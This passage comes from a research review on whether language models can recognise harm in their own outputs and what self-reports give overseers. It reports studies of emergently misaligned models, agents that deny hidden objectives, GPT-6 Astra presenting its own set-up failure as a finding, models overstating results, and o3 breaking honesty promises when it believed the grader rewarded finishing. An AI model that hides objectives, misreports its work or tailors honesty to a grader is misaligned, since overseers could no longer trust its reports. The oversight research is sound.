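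*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (Tagade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast when fine-tuned models were asked "Who are you?" 100 times. Most of the models gave many different answers and often failed to name their real developer. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code kept its usual identity, but its answers also became unstable when the researchers told it to respond as a Python string.

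How a model describes itself may therefore depend on the format of the question. A model trained on insecure code might call itself an ordinary assistant in normal conversation but describe itself differently when the prompt looks like code. Weckauff and colleagues could test this by putting their question about the two AI systems into a code format.

Wang and colleagues also found that insecure code produced the most distinctive mix of bad behaviour among their datasets. Their code models were less misaligned overall and more likely to talk about control or violating privacy, while models trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. They suspect the difference comes from how they generated the code data, so it may not apply to code in general.

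None of this explains the results for the models trained on security and legal advice, and Weckauff and colleagues say they don't know what separates the two groups of datasets. They did one training run per dataset. The split is unlikely to be due to chance, because Llama shows a similar one, but six datasets are too few to show which feature of the data matters.

### Self-knowledge or a character's answer?

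A model could call itself harmful without knowing anything about its own behaviour. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model first learns to imitate many characters, including real people, fictional villains and fictional AI systems. Later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to.

On this account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the assistant is. Someone who slips security flaws into a customer's program is more likely to be malicious, so training on such programs makes the assistant more like a malicious character. When a user then asks whether it is good or evil, the model answers as that character would, and it doesn't have to examine its past responses or its internal state to do so.

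On this account, a model trained on prompts that explicitly ask for insecure code shouldn't become broadly misaligned, because writing the code on request doesn't suggest malice. Marks and colleagues report that this prediction held.

Wang and colleagues found more direct evidence inside GPT-4o. They identified a feature (a direction in the model's internal activity) that was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports related features in four open models. Fine-tuning strengthened features for deception and sarcasm and weakened those for the assistant's identity. The researchers searched a million web documents for text that activated the features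 and found stories about villains and domination.

Some of the self-descriptions sound like a fictional villain's lines. When asked what goal they would pursue if nobody controlled them, the trivia models in the study by Vaugrante and colleagues gave answers such as "World Domination". Such answers can hardly describe anything the models had done, since they had been answering trivia questions.

Another experiment by Weckauff and colleagues provides the best evidence that self-description can change independently of behaviour. They trained Qwen models first on 600 examples in which an assistant claimed to be conscious, then on bad financial, medical or sports advice. These models rated themselves as more misaligned than models trained only on the bad advice, but gave harmful responses at nearly the same rate. If the ratings measured behaviour, they should have been nearly the same too.

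However, the persona account is flexible enough to fit almost any answer. A model playing a villain might boast of being evil, or it might claim to be trustworthy while secretly sabotaging a customer's program. Unless researchers can use the account to predict which data will produce which character, it explains only after the fact why some models call themselves aligned.

Tagade and colleagues argue that fine-tuning damages the assistant's normal character instead of replacing it with a coherent harmful one. After fine-tuning, nearly all of their models could pick out their own news summaries only about half the time, as if guessing. Harmful fine-tuning made Qwen and another open model more misaligned when the researchers also trained them on random answers about which summary was theirs.

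Both views could be partly right, because a model may consistently pick "misaligned" over "aligned" and still give inconsistent answers about who it is. Tagade and colleagues' fine-tuned models included Qwen trained on risky financial and bad medical advice, the same kinds of data that led Qwen to call itself misaligned almost every time.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for real self-knowledge. The model's report must depend on something inside the model that nobody could work out from the prompt alone, and the model must represent facts about its own states, not just be in them.

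The self-descriptions of harmful models probably meet the first condition. The original and fine-tuned models gave different answers to the same questions, so the difference must come from inside the models. The second condition is much harder to meet. A model could answer "harmful" either because its character had changed or because it had accurately observed that change, and the answer wouldn't show which.

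Research on other kinds of self-report doesn't settle whether models have privileged access to facts about themselves. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no privileged access in Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model was trained to predict its own behaviour, but the other model predicted that behaviour just as well after training on the same data. Nobody seems to have run this comparison on emergently misaligned models. In such a test, a second model could learn about the misaligned model's fine-tuning and then describe that model's character.

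Asking about particular faults would be another way to separate the explanations. A model playing a stock villain should claim the same faults whatever its training, while one with self-knowledge should name the faults it has. The results for the full-size GPT-4.1 models hint at self-knowledge. The one trained on wrong trivia gave itself its worst ratings for being unhelpful (0.89) and dishonest (0.76, where 1 is fully dishonest), which fits its training to give false answers. The one trained on insecure code gave itself its worst rating for being evil (0.66) and its mildest for being dishonest (0.33). Vaugrante and colleagues measured how harmful each model's responses were, but not how dishonest or unhelpful, so it's unclear whether these more specific self-descriptions were accurate.

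## Do larger and newer models assess themselves more accurately?

Larger models are better at judging whether their factual answers are right, but nobody has shown that the same is true of harm. In the few experiments that compare model sizes on harm, the larger model sometimes assesses itself more accurately and sometimes less.

Researchers can compare the self-assessments of models that differ in size, release date or developer. Size comparisons within one family are the easiest to interpret, because the models usually share most of their training data and methods. A later release may differ from its predecessor in data, training and size at once. Models from different developers differ in nearly everything, including what their developers consider harmful.

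### Larger models and factual answers

The best-known evidence that self-assessment improves with model size comes from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the larger models' confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

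The researchers also had each model answer open questions, then measured the probability it assigned to each answer being true. Larger models were better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, although models tended to rate their own answers as plausible. Showing a model several of its other attempts at the same question also helped.

This might not carry over to harm. A trivia question has the same correct answer whoever asks it, and a larger model has usually learned more of those answers. Whether a response is harmful depends partly on a definition, and knowing more facts doesn't reveal which definition a judge is using. Many harmful responses also come from jailbreaks, which are designed to mislead the model, and few of the factual questions were designed to do that.

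Kadavath and colleagues also worked mostly with models that had not been trained as assistants. The few they tested that had been trained on human feedback looked badly calibrated until the researchers rescaled their probabilities. Today's assistants have also had safety training, which affects their answers about harm and about themselves.

Even for facts, the result depended on the question's format. When the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", the models became less accurate and less well calibrated.

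### Size and self-rated harm

Vaugrante and colleagues compare model sizes most directly, because they put the full, mini and nano versions of GPT-4.1 through the same sequence of harmful fine-tuning and retraining. Each cell below gives judged harm, then self-rated harm, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Version | Full | Mini | Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.07 / 0.00 | 0.08 / 0.00 | 0.07 / 0.06 |
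| Trained on wrong trivia | 0.80 / 0.64 | 0.60 / 0.59 | 0.73 / 0.63 |
| Then retrained on correct trivia | 0.18 / 0.00 | 0.52 / 0.26 | 0.60 / 0.17 |
| Trained on insecure code | 0.41 / 0.59 | 0.56 / 0.24 | 0.21 / 0.27 |
| Then retrained on secure code | 0.17 / 0.08 | 0.32 / 0.31 | 0.23 / 0.31 |

After retraining on correct trivia, all three models rated themselves much less harmful. The full model's behaviour had improved about as much as its self-rating, with judged harm falling from 0.80 to 0.18, but the two smaller models still gave many harmful responses. Anyone who relied on nano's self-rating of 0.17 would have thought the retraining had mostly worked.

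The full model's self-rating fell much as the smaller models' did. The main difference is that retraining worked on the full model, so its self-rating could be more accurate without the model being better at assessing itself. A model that always called itself harmless after retraining would look accurate at full size and badly wrong at the two smaller sizes.

The models trained on code don't follow the same pattern. Mini became the most harmful of the three but gave itself the lowest harm rating. Retraining then reduced its judged harm from 0.56 to 0.32, while its self-rating rose slightly. Nano's judged harm was 0.21 before retraining and 0.23 after, a difference that could easily be chance, so there was no drop in harm that its self-rating could have reflected.

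Mini's odd result may be partly an artefact. The published spread of its self-ratings after retraining is zero for all six traits the researchers asked about, which suggests that some question formats produced no usable answers.

Overall, the full model was no more accurate than the smaller ones. The average gap between judged and self-rated harm across the five versions was 0.14 at every size. The full model ranked its five versions slightly better, with a rank correlation of 0.82 versus 0.60 for mini and 0.70 for nano, but five versions are far too few for that difference to mean much.

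The models also differed in ways other than size. The researchers used a learning-rate setting of 0.1 for nano and 2 for the other two models, so nano's behaviour may have changed less for reasons unrelated to its size. The full GPT-4.1 was also the judge, and its fine-tuned versions may have applied a standard for harm closer to the judge's than the smaller models did.

The jailbreak experiments by Ding and colleagues also gave mixed results. In both the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, the larger model recognised more of the harmful prompts, but its judgments predicted its own behaviour better only in the Qwen family. The larger Llama model complied with a greater share of the prompts it had recognised as harmful than the smaller one did.

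The smaller model did better at checking its finished responses in the only comparison within a commercial family. GPT-4o mini caught about 92% of the responses that counted as successful attacks, while GPT-4o caught about 69%. Mini wrongly flagged correct exam answers only slightly more often than GPT-4o did, so greater strictness probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

### Stronger models and their own mistakes

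Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but they may be worse at noticing the ones they make. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven other models. The researchers used mathematics problems, factual questions and programming tasks so they could check which answers were correct.

The stronger models preferred their own answers more often, and they were usually right to. On mathematics problems where only one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5 72B was right 97% of the times it chose its own. In the few cases where its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time.

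A self-check for harm could fail in the same way. If a model rarely gives harmful responses, it can be right nearly every time it calls a response harmless and still miss most of the harmful ones.

The next table shows how often models preferred their own wrong answer to another model's right one, averaged over the seven other models.

| Model | Mathematics | Facts | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
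| Qwen2.5 7B | 57% | 64% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86% | 73% | 63% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 57% | 48% | 42% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 64% | 47% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | 48% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39% | 52% | 68% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34% | 73% | 44% |

The rate rises clearly with size for Qwen but only slightly for Llama 3.1. For Gemma, it rises on mathematics and hardly changes on the other two tasks. The developer can matter more than size. On mathematics, the rate is 86% for Qwen2.5 72B and below 40% for the two Llama models of almost the same size.

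The 86% average is less reliable than it looks. Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own wrong answer 100% of the time against five of the other models, but only 53% of the time against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral Small. Those five models are weaker and would seldom have solved a problem that Qwen got wrong, so each 100% is probably based on only a few cases.

The models also got different problems wrong. A strong model fails mainly on hard problems, so it could prefer its own answer because the problem is hard rather than because the answer is its own. The same could be true of GPT-5's verdicts on its own faulty programs.

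Reasoning before the verdict helped. When Qwen2.5 32B wrote out its reasoning first, the rate on mathematics fell from 71% to 56%, and it was 35% for a version that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. Many newer models reason before they answer, so they might catch more of their own mistakes than older models of the same size.

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that larger models favour themselves less. They measured how often a model preferred its own response to another model's, then subtracted how often three strong LLM judges preferred that same response. The difference was 41.7 percentage points for Qwen2.5 0.5B and 2.1 for Qwen2.5 14B.

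The two results are compatible because *Beyond the Surface* averages over all comparisons, including the many in which a strong model's response really is better, while the earlier table covers only cases where the model's own answer was wrong.

Favouritism may also explain little of the smallest model's very large excess. Its opponent was Llama 3.1 70B, which presumably wrote the better response nearly every time. If the small model had chosen at random, it would have given itself about half of the wins, an excess of nearly 50 points.

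Training can also matter as much as size. In one comparison, Llama 3.1 8B had an excess of 25.6 points before it was trained as an assistant and 0.2 points afterwards. But differences of a few points are hard to interpret, because the three judges gave one model a win rate three points higher than human raters did.

According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), a newer study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues found that greater capability didn't reduce self-preference and could make it worse. This fits the results for Qwen, but both results concern which responses models prefer, not how they judge harm.

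Some small models approve almost anything. In one informal test, ten models with 7 or 8 billion parameters judged whether 600 responses from one of them, Ghost 7B, were complete and competent. By that standard, working instructions for a crime should have passed. A human judge passed 57% of the responses. Six of the models, including Ghost 7B itself, passed more than 95%, so their verdicts did little to separate adequate responses from inadequate ones. The test included no larger models, so it can't show whether size would have helped.

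### Newer releases and different developers

There is very little evidence on successive releases. Gondil found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 forecast its refusals more accurately than Claude Sonnet 4, although its sensitivity was slightly lower. Chen, Wei and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B and a later release of the same size, Llama 3.3 70B. The later model preferred its own wrong answers less often on programming tasks (44% against 68%) but more often on factual questions (73% against 52%).

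Comparisons between developers are even weaker evidence about the effect of capability. Llama 3.1 405B had the worst calibration of the four models Gondil tested despite its size, but it also differed from the others in its safety training and in how often it gave partial refusals. A model can also agree with a judge more often simply because their developers have similar standards for what counts as harmful.

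In an early experiment, Kadavath and colleagues trained two models of about equal ability on different data, then taught them to predict which questions each could answer. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. How well a model knows which factual questions it can answer may therefore depend on what it has learned as well as on how capable it is.

### The models of late 2026

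Strong recent models still make mistakes and don't always recognise them. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of the models, including the two that ranked highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

In an earlier round of the same project, GPT-6 Astra misjudged its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the other models' abilities instead of a fault in its own set-up.

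Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, found a similar problem when they asked models to invent a new training method. The best attempts achieved 15% of the improvement of a recent human-designed method, but the models overstated their results in their write-ups.

These tests measured the quality of the work, not its safety, so a model that overrates its research could still recognise when a response would help someone commit a crime. They also don't show whether newer models overrate their work more or less than earlier ones, because earlier models didn't do the same self-assessment task.

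No published study seems to have compared how accurately the models of late 2026 and their predecessors judge harm in their own responses. A fair comparison would need human labels, and each model's harmful responses would have to be equally hard to recognise. Otherwise a newer model could look worse only because the few harmful responses it still gives are subtle.

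## What can a self-assessment tell an overseer?

An overseer can treat a model's self-assessment as a test that misses some harm and raises some false alarms. How much an admission or a denial should change the overseer's mind depends on how often each error occurs and how common harm is.

### Why an admission tells more than a denial

Suppose that 2% of a model's responses are harmful. When asked, the model admits 60% of those and wrongly accuses itself on 1% of the rest. In 10,000 responses, that gives:

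| | Model admits harm | Model denies harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Harmless | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Total | 218 | 9,782 | 10,000 |

Before the overseer asks, any one response has a 2% chance of being harmful. If the model admits harm, the chance rises to 120 / 218, or about 55%. If it denies harm, the chance falls to 80 / 9,782, or about 0.8%. An admission therefore changes the overseer's estimate much more than a denial does.

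The same result follows from a rule about odds:

odds after the answer = odds before × (share of harmful responses that get this answer / share of harmless responses that get it)

The ratio is 60 for an admission (0.60 / 0.01) and about 0.4 for a denial (0.40 / 0.99). The first ratio is large only because the model rarely labels harmless responses as harmful. If it mislabeled 5% of them, an admission would raise the probability of harm to just 20%.

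If a model denies harm equally often whether or not the response is harmful, the ratio is 1 and the overseer's estimate of the risk stays at 2% after a denial.

Some real models come close to this. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) gave GPT-4.1 agents an ordinary task and a second one, such as getting a user's email address, and told them to keep the second confidential. When asked directly, the agents always denied having a hidden objective. Blandfort and Pawar also found that, on two of their tests, models given only a description of the situation almost always denied the behavior. Llama 3.3 70B put its rate of giving in to a user's objections at 0% for every subject.

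### What does it add to a classifier?

Most overseers will already have a harmfulness classifier, so the value of a self-assessment depends on how much harm it catches that the classifier misses. Suppose the classifier misses 20 of the 200 harmful responses, or 10%. If the self-assessment's errors are independent of the classifier's, it will flag 60% of those 20, the same share as for other harmful responses, and only 8 of the 200, or 4%, will escape both. But if it flags none of the 20, the two together will still miss 10%.

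Most cases will fall somewhere between these. If m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and φ is the correlation between the misses (0 if they are independent), then:

share that both miss = m₁m₂ + φ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

With miss rates of 0.10 and 0.40, the probability that both checks miss a harmful response is 0.04 + 0.147φ, where φ is the correlation between their misses. This reaches 10%, the first check's miss rate alone, when φ is about 0.41, so a moderate correlation is enough to make the self-assessment useless as a second check. Even with independent errors, reviewers would have to read up to 98 harmless responses to find the 12 extra harmful ones.

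### How far do errors overlap?

No one seems to have measured the correlation between a model's self-assessments and a classifier's verdicts. The closest evidence is about how often different models make the same mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. A hundred people had labelled each pair. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so nine models carried about as much information as two independent ones:

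effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

In the invented example, a correlation of 0.39 means that the classifier and the model miss the same 9.7% of harm, so the self-assessment would catch at most one of the classifier's 20 misses. At 0.16, the lowest correlation Kohli found between any two models, it would catch about seven. This is only a rough guide, because Kohli's task had nothing to do with harm.

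*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) also finds a lot of overlap in the wrong answers that 71 models gave to multiple-choice exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. The overlap was greater among more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that LLM judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves.

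A judge with a different design doesn't necessarily make different errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared LLM judges with two classifier-like models that return only probabilities. The LLM judges repeated 96% of one model's most confident errors and 86.5% of the other's. If the errors had been independent, they would have repeated about half.

The evidence on harm itself is more encouraging, because one judge can catch many harmful responses that another misses. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight automated judges on 1,040 responses from two Llama models under attack. Human raters had labelled 48 of these responses as successful attacks. The HarmBench classifier missed 21 of the 48, but Llama Guard 3 missed only 3, so it must have caught at least 18 of the HarmBench classifier's misses. Llama Guard 3 caught more partly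 because it flagged responses more readily, with 20 false alarms to the HarmBench classifier's 6.

When a model responds to a request instead of refusing, whatever kept it from refusing may also affect its verdict on the response, a disadvantage that neither classifier has.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, found a problem of this kind in detectors that read a model's internal activity. They compared 38 detectors on 15 models with the models' own refusals. To make the comparison fair, they set each detector to flag the same number of harmless prompts as the model refused. Detectors that read the activity just before the response caught 44% of harmful prompts, while refusals caught 32%.

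But these detectors largely tracked the model's decision to refuse. Some of their advantage came from refusals that a phrase list had missed. Such a detector can flag requests the model is likely to refuse, but it can't catch harmful requests the model readily answers, which are the ones an overseer most needs help with.

Signals from earlier in the prompt depended less on the refusal decision but detected harm poorly when the researchers reworded the requests. In all 15 models, a simple classifier based on words and word pairs did better than Zhao and colleagues' detector. Stated self-assessments may behave differently from these internal signals, but the same comparison would be a good test of them.

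### Is it worth asking?

The best argument for self-assessments is that they require only one more short run of the model, with no labelled examples or access to its internals. In the invented example, an overseer who read the 218 responses the model classified as harmful would find 120 that were. Reading 218 responses chosen at random would turn up about four.

Asking a model can also reveal things that its output doesn't. Li and colleagues chose secret tasks that were hard to notice, and an LLM judge reading the transcripts detected almost none of them, but the agents usually disclosed them after some extra training. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) found that even without extra training, models can often detect conflicts between their instructions, or violations in their own output, when that is their only task. Adding such checks substantially improved compliance in several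 settings.

However, a model's answers depend heavily on the question. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested 14 models with implanted quirks on three prompts and found that confession rates varied greatly with both the quirk and the prompt. A control model without the quirks also confessed, in specific and alarming terms, to goals that mostly followed from the question's wording.

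An overseer can partly control for the effect of wording by fixing the question in advance and putting the same question to a model known to be safe. If the safe model rates itself harmful as often as the tested model does, the tested model's rating is not evidence that it is harmful.

The word "harmful" may be a poor choice. Li and colleagues asked about hidden objectives, honesty, compliance and harm, and the questions about harm worked worst. Some of the secret tasks, such as booking overpriced flights, were undesirable but not obviously harmful. Li and colleagues also suspect that safety training makes models more reluctant to call themselves "harmful" or "unsafe" than "non-compliant".

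Training history is harder to correct for. Some harmful models call themselves aligned, and wording the question better may not change that. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) fine-tuned a model to avoid certain ingredients. The model's compliance rose from 4% to 90%, but its score for reporting the rule when asked fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5.

Other models' behaviour may also predict what a model will do better than its own forecast does. When Blandfort and Pawar's models had only a description of a situation, their forecasts of their own behaviour had a correlation of 0.04 with what they did. The average measured behaviour of other models had a correlation of 0.53. This is a strong reason to test a model rather than ask it how it will behave. It matters less for checking a finished response, because the model can then read the text it is assessing.

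### Getting better answers

The simplest improvement is to ask in a fresh context, which avoids most of the self-attribution bias. Khullar and colleagues note that a follow-up question in the same conversation is easier for developers to set up and can use less computation, because the model reuses processing it has already done. They warn that asking this way probably makes monitoring worse.

Questions with graded answers let the overseer choose how cautious to be, but only if the model uses the whole scale. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, an LLM judge scored responses from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as harmful gave an attack success rate of 4.6%, while counting only the top score gave 1.3%. Moving the cutoff hardly changed the rate for a judge that scored from 0 to 10, because nearly all its scores were near 0 or 10.

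The 4.6% also equals the human raters' figure, but the judge's kappa with the raters was only 0.65 because they sometimes disagreed about which responses were harmful. An overseer who chose a cutoff just to match a known rate of harm could likewise flag the wrong responses.

Asking models to compare situations can work when direct questions fail. Blandfort and Pawar asked models which of two situations would produce more of a behaviour, and their answers' correlation with measured behaviour rose from 0.04 to 0.22. A model that denies ever misbehaving can therefore still indicate where its misbehaviour is more likely. But the correlation also rose, to 0.16, when models were asked about rates of behaviour in AI agents in general instead of their own, so much of the improvement probably doesn't come from self-knowledge.

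Whatever the format, the overseer should set the cutoff using the model's own outputs, since Khullar and colleagues found that testing a monitor on other models' outputs can make it look better than it is.

People then have to label some of those outputs, because there is no other way to measure the two error rates. They have to label many denials. In the invented example, a random sample of 500 denials would contain about four harmful responses. Finding four is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 2%, and the rate would be 2% if denials carried no information.

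Self-assessments can't replace most of this labelling. A model that judges itself is no more capable than the model it evaluates, and Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that correcting such a judge's errors can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

### Sending doubtful cases to people

Gondil proposes that people review only the refusal forecasts that a model is unsure about. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest confidence to 85% of its forecasts, and 98.3% of those were right.

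The method works much less well for some other models. The table, calculated from Gondil's figures, shows what would happen if people reviewed every forecast below the highest confidence.

| Model | Forecasts sent to people | Share of all errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21% | 6% |

With Sonnet 4.5, reviewing about one forecast in seven would catch two thirds of the errors, but with Llama, reviewing one in five would catch fewer errors than reviewing the same number at random. An overseer therefore has to test this way of choosing forecasts to review on each model before relying on it.

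These are still refusal forecasts, so the 98.3% can't be taken as the accuracy of confident verdicts about harm.

Sending the doubtful cases to a stronger model instead would be cheaper, but it may not improve accuracy much. Rao and Callison-Burch passed their classifiers' least confident verdicts to LLM judges. Even with cutoffs chosen using the correct answers, this beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, because the judges mostly made mistakes on the same cases. Human reviewers also make mistakes, but theirs are more likely to be on different cases.

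### What happens when training changes the reports?

Training can change a model's self-reports even when nobody intends it to. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic puzzles in 20 runs that differed only in random seed. The reward depended only on solving the puzzle. Across runs, the model solved 34% to 49% of the puzzles but admitted 26% to 90% of its failures.

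Even tiny differences in how the hardware rounded numbers could change the outcome. The researchers saw the same instability with a neutral phrase, "Thanks for the question", if training didn't specify when to use it. Once they tied the phrase to an explicit cue, nearly every run used it correctly. Admissions of failure seem to vary because the reward doesn't constrain them.

The researchers made admissions more consistent by penalising the model for drifting from its earlier behaviour on failed attempts, though this reduced the number of puzzles the small models solved. These admissions concern wrong answers, but if admissions of harm are equally unstable, the error rates an overseer measures for one version of a model may not hold for the next, even if both versions perform equally well.

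Developers can also train models to report honestly. Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short examples in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether the answer was right. None of the examples involved hidden objectives. Yet when the researchers asked the fine-tuned agents about hidden objectives, the F1 score for detecting those objectives rose from 0 to 0.98, and at most 1% of agents without one confessed to having one.

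Half of the agents in that test had a hidden objective. If only one in a thousand did, roughly nine in ten confessions could be false, though a confession would still be a good reason to investigate.

The training worked best when the admissions matched what the model believed. On hard questions that the model consistently got wrong, teaching it to call its answers false, which was correct but contrary to its belief, removed most of the benefit. Teaching it to call them true, which matched its belief, restored much of the benefit. This suggests that correcting a model's self-assessments with an outside judge's labels could backfire if the model doesn't recognize the harm, since it might learn to say things it has no grounds for.

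Some of the confessions may reflect weaker obedience rather than greater honesty. The agents had instructions to keep the objective secret, and the fine-tuned model followed its developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones in 61% of cases instead of 72%. The objectives were also written in the prompt, whereas a model that picked up a harmful tendency in training might be unable to describe it, even if it was honest.

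One way to avoid such side effects is to keep the reporting separate from the model that does the work. Li and colleagues had a fine-tuned copy answer questions about the original model's transcripts, and it detected hidden objectives only slightly less well. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains honest reporting into a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the model works, so this training can't change the model's ordinary behaviour.

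The choice of reward matters even more than where the reporter is placed. If admitting harm lowers the reward for the response, training teaches the model to deny harm, so its denials give an overseer no useful evidence. OpenAI's confessions method rewards the honesty of the report separately from the quality of the main answer.

*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards a model when its description of itself matches its behaviour. In one experiment, an outside model used the descriptions to predict which requests the trained model would refuse, and its success rose from 36% to 92%. Training can produce the match by changing either the description or the behaviour, so a model could score well by accurately describing a harmful policy. The description would still help an overseer, who could read it and object to the policy.

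Any reward that depends on a grader carries a further risk. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each version on invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The copies then faced a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

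| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. A model like this might assess itself accurately when it believes the grader rewards accuracy, and differently when it believes otherwise. The researchers didn't test self-assessments, and they didn't use the version of o3 that OpenAI released.

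Even an honest model could become less useful as a second check if developers reward it for predicting a classifier's verdicts, because it will probably learn the classifier's mistakes too. Its agreement with the classifier would rise, but so would the share of harm that both miss, from 4% towards 10%.

Researchers could test these self-reports with the method Højmark and colleagues used. They could give two copies of a model opposite beliefs about whether the grader rewards admissions, then ask both about the same harmful responses. If one copy admitted much more than the other, the overseer would know that the answers depended on what the model believed about the grader as well as on the harm.
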